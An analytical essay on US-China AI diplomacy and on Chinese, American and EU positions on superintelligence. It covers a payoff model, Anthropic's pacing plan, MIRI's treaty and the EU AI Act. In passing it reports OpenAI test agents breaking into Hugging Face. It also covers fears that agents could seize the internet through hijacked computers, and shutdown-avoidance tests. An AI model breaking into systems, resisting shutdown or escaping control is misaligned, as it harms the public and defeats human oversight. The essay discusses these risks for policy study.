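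Neither government had explained by 28 November how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Rivalry and shared danger

One view is that these talks can't produce real limits, because each country fears that holding back would help the other. The opposite view is that both countries have a reason not to build a superintelligence nobody controls, because it would threaten them both. A simple model with invented numbers shows when each view is right.

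Suppose China and the United States each decide whether to hold back from superintelligence or race to build it. A country that races alone gains 10 points of advantage, and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gains on the other. Both would lose 1,000 points in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is zero if both hold back, 2% if one races and 2.5% if both do. The table gives one country's average result.

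| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −30 |
| **Race** | −10 | −25 |

A country does better by holding back if it expects its rival to do the same, because the 20 points of expected damage outweigh the 10 points of advantage, but it does better by racing if it expects its rival to race. Shared danger therefore makes a limit possible, but each side needs good reason to believe the other is keeping to it.

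If the leaders think the danger is smaller, with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe when one country races and 0.6% when both do, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. The argument that rivalry makes limits impossible applies to this case, and it depends on what leaders believe about the risk as well as on their hostility.

Both governments currently act as if the danger were small or distant. Bessent told his interviewer that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Washington also tightened its restrictions on AI chips around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect this to test the détente. In China, the minister of state security did not include loss of control among the headings of his September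 list of AI risks, and Huawei's chairman wanted to speed up because he thought the risks could not be felt otherwise.

China has long resisted American attempts to draw it into nuclear arms talks. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and notes that this gap gives China less reason to accept limits. By the same reasoning, Beijing would probably reject a freeze on AI that kept the American lead in computing power.

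But hostile countries have limited dangerous technologies before. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and by 1972 they had agreed to missile limits that they could check by satellite. The treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it with a huge weapons programme. This difference in verification supports the model's conclusion that an agreement on superintelligence would need a way to catch cheating.

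The talks could help by changing what each side believes about the danger. Former American officials quoted in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, say the dialogue gives Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That gives Washington a good reason to attend, but it also gives Beijing a reason to reveal very little. Testing methods are easier to share than models. If Chinese and American laboratories ran the same test for whether a model tries to avoid being shut down, and both got worrying results, each government would have evidence from its own systems without having to trust the other's warnings.

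## How Chinese positions compare with American and European ones

No law in China, the United States or the European Union forbids building superintelligence. People within each disagree about whether to build it, often more sharply than their governments disagree with one another.

| Question | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is superintelligence coming? | Alibaba's chief says yes, most founders speak only of AGI, and some academics call it hype | Leading laboratories say AI is starting to improve itself; some scholars doubt forecasts of rapid change | The Commission's president expected human-like reasoning by 2026; scientists objected |
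| Which danger comes first? | Political security for the security minister, loss of control for some scientists | Losing to China for the government, loss of control and misuse for the laboratories | Harm to health, safety and rights, with loss of control added for the largest models |
| Who should set limits? | The Party and ministries at home, the UN abroad | Companies, says the White House; government too, says Anthropic | Legislators and the Commission |
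| May a state forbid building it? | Four prominent scholars back a prohibition | Campaigners want a ban, and the government opposes even a moratorium | The law bans some uses and lets officials withdraw a model from sale |
| Is slowing down acceptable? | Most policy experts are sceptical | Several company heads say yes, the president says no | Brussels has proposed delaying its own rules, not AI |

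### Expectations and fears

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. A year earlier, Eddie Wu of Alibaba had described this process, known as recursive self-improvement, as a stage still to come. Wu named no safeguards, while Amodei thinks companies should pursue self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

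Chinese and American sceptics also make similar arguments. The American political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of, which is close to Liu Yongmou's complaint that engineers have no agreed definition of AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, but biological warfare still became a real risk.

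European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in May 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year, rather than around 2050 as officials had once assumed. A group of scientists publicly asked her to retract the claim, which they saw as company marketing.

The American and Chinese governments both worry first about an opponent, so they differ less about AI's dangers than their rhetoric suggests. Chen Yixin, China's security minister, began his list of AI risks with "hostile forces". In MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson rejects a moratorium because "China will overlap us", and Trump calls the warnings exaggerated and says that "whoever wins AI, wins". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, shares part of this fear. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026)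 quotes him as writing that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in "grave danger".

### Anthropic's plan to slow down

Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes current models are capable enough to be worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

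Eric Xu of Huawei also argued that people learn from capable models what the risks are, but he drew the opposite conclusion and suggested that Chinese companies speed up.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents also changed Amodei's mind. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, no better aligned but more capable, could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

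1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
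3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". By December, Amodei was suggesting that companies pause for 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and said that the government might be able to block training or releases, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of an Axios report.

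Such a pause slows fast development proportionally more than slow development. If a company takes 180 days to produce each generation, a 90-day pause cuts its pace by a third. If self-improving AI shortened the work to 10 days, the same pause would cut the pace by nine tenths, and nobody could produce more than about four generations a year. The rule is therefore mild now and strict in an intelligence explosion, when people would most need the time. But it doesn't limit how much each generation improves, so a single generation could still be a leap like the one described in China's 2025 safety framework.

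ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei also ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. He considered a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. He thought it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for self-improvement. Chinese scientists and the head of Zhipu had already signed something close to the ban and the speed limit in Beijing in 2024. China also tests consumer models before release, though largely for political content.

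The larger obstacle is the plan's effect on the American lead. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. If the United States is six months ahead and both countries halve their pace, China would need a year to reach the current American level, so a proportional slowdown would keep it behind for longer. A fixed pause between model generations would appeal more to Beijing, because it would slow whichever country was improving its models fastest. Amodei also wants to keep export controls, which Chinese officials objected to most.

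### Washington's answer

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told the company heads to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to stop pretending that they needed permission. He also pointed out that they would face huge liability claims if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. This is a fair reply to a company that can delay its own models, but it doesn't answer Amodei's point that a company acting alone would lose its place to a less careful one.

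On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". The pact calls for four layers of control and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and refers vaguely to future laws. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

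American frontier policy resembles China's safety frameworks in that both describe good practice and attach no penalties. The main difference is that Chinese regulators can refuse to let a company launch a public chatbot, while the American review is voluntary.

Some American critics think the White House has left the decision to the wrong people. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the industry should not police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. Karpf also argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. Sacks, who wants less regulation, calls Amodei's later proposals regulatory capture, meaning rules a company shapes to suit itself. Anthropic's motives matter less than whether outsiders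 write and enforce the rule, because a rule that applied equally to Anthropic would limit it too.

### The case for an international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California considers pacing far too weak. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers grow an AI through training and do not design its aims, so it will end up with aims that nobody chose. They say a superintelligence with such aims would use the resources people need to live, and nobody would survive to learn from the failure.

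Zeng Yi's argument in *People's Daily* has almost the same structure as Yudkowsky and Soares's, but its conclusion is weaker. They expect that a superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, while Zeng treats a malevolent superintelligence as one possibility and still hopes for an altruistic one. Zeng's claim is enough to support waiting. The stronger claim matters more when waiting has serious drawbacks, for example if it would mean threatening another country with force.

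In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. Governments would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, so that they would not have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved.

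Amodei calls a stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are large, and that developers can build it safely. A treaty that bound China would address the first concern, so feasibility depends mainly on verification. The main disagreement is over whether developers can build AI safely. If they can, as Amodei believes, a halt would delay cures without making anyone safer. MIRI believes they can't, in which case slower progress would only postpone the catastrophe.

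Enforcement is the weakest part of MIRI's case. Yudkowsky has argued that countries should be willing to destroy a data centre that breaks the treaty, even if that risks a wider war. This threat might be credible against a small state, but much less so against China or the United States, which both have nuclear weapons. The research restrictions would also be unpopular in China, where companies and officials promote the open publication of models. These difficulties make it unlikely that governments will agree to MIRI's terms before they share its view of the danger, though they don't mean that a superintelligence would be safe.

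### What the EU regulates

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and some forms of manipulation. It allows high-risk uses, such as in hiring or medical devices, if they meet requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. Some other systems, including chatbots, must tell people they are dealing with AI. The Act adds no new duties for most uses.

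Superintelligence does not fit easily into these tiers, because a general model has no single use. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models. Under these rules, a model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. MIRI's treaty would forbid training runs at a tenth of the Act's threshold.

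A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but it can miss efficient models. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation used in training by multiplying six by the number of parameters in use and by the number of text fragments in training. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it would first have to know that the model was dangerous.

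A code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks. Companies that sign the code promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This promise is close to the Seoul commitments that Zhipu signed. But the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

European law is ahead of China's on frontier models. It sets a numerical threshold, whereas China's 2024 framework only proposed "a certain threshold", and it lets officials fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But it shares the main gap in the Chinese rules. The Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and it is debatable how far it covers a powerful model that a company uses only in-house. A laboratory whose model trains its own successors might therefore make a lot of progress before either the CAC or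 the Commission clearly had the power to stop it.

Europeans also disagree about how strict to be. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for the most general models and preferred codes of conduct. At the time, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were trying to catch up with American laboratories.

### Is there a race, and is China in it?

Rendall and colleagues argue that an American race to superintelligence would bring three dangers. The first is that the United States might lose.

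The second is war. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time in a crisis and might tempt a weaker nuclear power to automate launch decisions. Governments can count missiles but cannot measure an AI system's abilities, so both sides might believe they would win a conflict. A country that saw its rival's AI begin an intelligence explosion might also attack first for fear of losing its nuclear deterrent, though Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could defeat every countermeasure that protects one.

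The third danger is that everyone loses control of the winner's AI. Racing takes time and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy and rewards whoever drops precautions. The least careful developer may then decide the outcome. If ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%.

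The three philosophers and political theorists argue that China does not yet seem intent on this race. At least in public, it is not obviously talking or acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, and they see little of the secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a Chinese effort was created and promoted almost entirely by American actors. Many of those actors are technology companies that would benefit from lighter regulation. On this view, American talk of a race could lead to an actual race.

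The best argument against this reading is that China's restraint may reflect a shortage of advanced chips. A country that wanted to race but could not buy enough of them might behave much as China does, copying methods that others had proved, releasing models openly to win users, and putting AI to work in industry. Openness is also weak evidence about intentions, because a follower gains more from it than a leader does. China is not completely open either. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

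Companies can also race without an order from the state. Wu announced a path to superintelligence and a budget for it, and China's Five-Year Plan calls for ways to reach AGI. Zhipu's plan for a "fully self-training" model drew attention in November 2026, the month after the paper.

On balance, the view that China is not racing to build superintelligence is more convincing for the Chinese government than for China's leading companies. A government set on reaching superintelligence first would probably concentrate its scarce chips in one or two huge projects, but Beijing's main policy is to spread AI through factories and public services. That policy could change quickly if more chips became available or if Chinese leaders decided that an American superintelligence was near.

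Whether China is racing to build superintelligence affects how Washington should act. If China is not racing, American restraint may prevent a race. If it is, there is a stronger case for the strategy that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024, in which the United States builds a large lead and then uses part of it for safety work during the intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would not attack first and that an American government would choose to use its lead for safety. The lead must also be long enough for the safety work. If the work takes a year and the lead is three months, the leading country must either go ahead before the work is finished or fall behind.

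Their most practical proposal is that rival countries share what they learn about alignment, which works whether or not China is racing. Each country has a reason to share because none benefits when a rival loses control of an AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Alignment research is harder to separate from ordinary research, however, because a method that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it a better product.

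### What surveys can compare

Public opinion differs more clearly between countries than official policy does. In the Lloyd's Register Foundation's 2019 World Risk Poll, interviewers asked about 150,000 people in 142 countries whether machines that can think and make decisions would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. In China, 59% said help and 9% said harm, compared with 38% and 43% in Europe and 41% and 47% in North America.

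Ipsos found a similar gap in 2024, when it surveyed about 23,700 adults online in 32 countries. In China, 83% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. But Ipsos warns that its online samples in China and some other countries are more urban, educated and well-off than the general population. People in China may also be less willing to criticise a government priority.

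Neither survey covered superintelligence. Zeng Yi's 2021 survey and the American survey for the 2025 Statement did, but comparing their results would be misleading because Zeng's question also included human-level systems, and a person could favour developing those and still want to hold off on superintelligence.

Evidence about researchers is older and thinner. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, asking when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent with a first degree from China gave an even chance of this within 28 years, compared with 76 years for those with first degrees from the United States. This contradicts the idea that Chinese experts have always been more sceptical of advanced AI, and Zeng's conclusion that Chinese respondents expected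 it later than foreign experts did. However, the national groups were small, only about a fifth of the researchers approached answered, and many of those with Chinese degrees may have been working abroad.

Forecasts have since moved to earlier dates. Rendall and colleagues report that the 2,778 researchers in Grace's 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The survey predates the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, so it is a poor guide to what researchers expect now.

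### Culture, politics or chips?

A common explanation is that Chinese culture values the group and harmony, while Western culture values the individual and control. Some evidence points to a difference of this kind. Xiao Ge and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2024 that Chinese respondents cared less than European Americans about controlling AI and more about feeling connected to it. This might help explain why so many people in Zeng's survey thought strong AI could live in harmony with humanity.

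Culture does not explain official policy well. If Chinese people care less about control, culture does not explain why Xi insists that AI stay "always under human control". The Party's wish to prevent organised opposition explains much better why Chen's list begins with political security and why chatbots must pass tests on "core socialist values". Culture also changes slowly, but the Party press went from hardly mentioning human survival to warning about threats to it within a few years.

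Optimism about AI is not specific to Chinese culture. In Ipsos's 2024 survey, 80% of Indonesians and 77% of Thais saw more benefits than drawbacks, as did 76% of Saudis and 71% of Indians in 2022. These countries have very different traditions, but many have had rapid economic growth within living memory, which may lead people to associate new technology with a better life.

Market position explains many of the disagreements inside each country. Wu sells cloud computing and predicts that the future will need a great deal of it. Huawei sells chips and suggests speeding up. Chinese developers that trail the American leaders release open models. Two of the European governments that resisted binding rules had national companies to protect. But market position doesn't explain some of the most important cases. For example, Amodei runs a leading laboratory and wants the government to have the power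 to block its training runs, although critics suspect that he expects such rules to hurt competitors more.

For scientists like Andrew Yao and Zeng in China and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in Canada, shared evidence and professional contact seem to matter more than nationality. All four supported the 2025 Statement, although they live under different governments and in different cultures. Yao and Bengio also helped bring scientists together in the dialogues that produced the Beijing red lines.

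If a shortage of chips is the main reason that Chinese companies talk about applications and robots, they should talk more about superintelligence as they get more computing power. Alibaba, which had the money to plan a very large expansion of its data centres, was the first established Chinese giant to do so. But one company is not enough to settle the matter, and Tencent, which is also rich, has made more modest claims. If the prediction is right, China's preference for practical uses could fade as Huawei makes more chips or the United States allows more chip exports, so foreign governments should not treat it as permanent.
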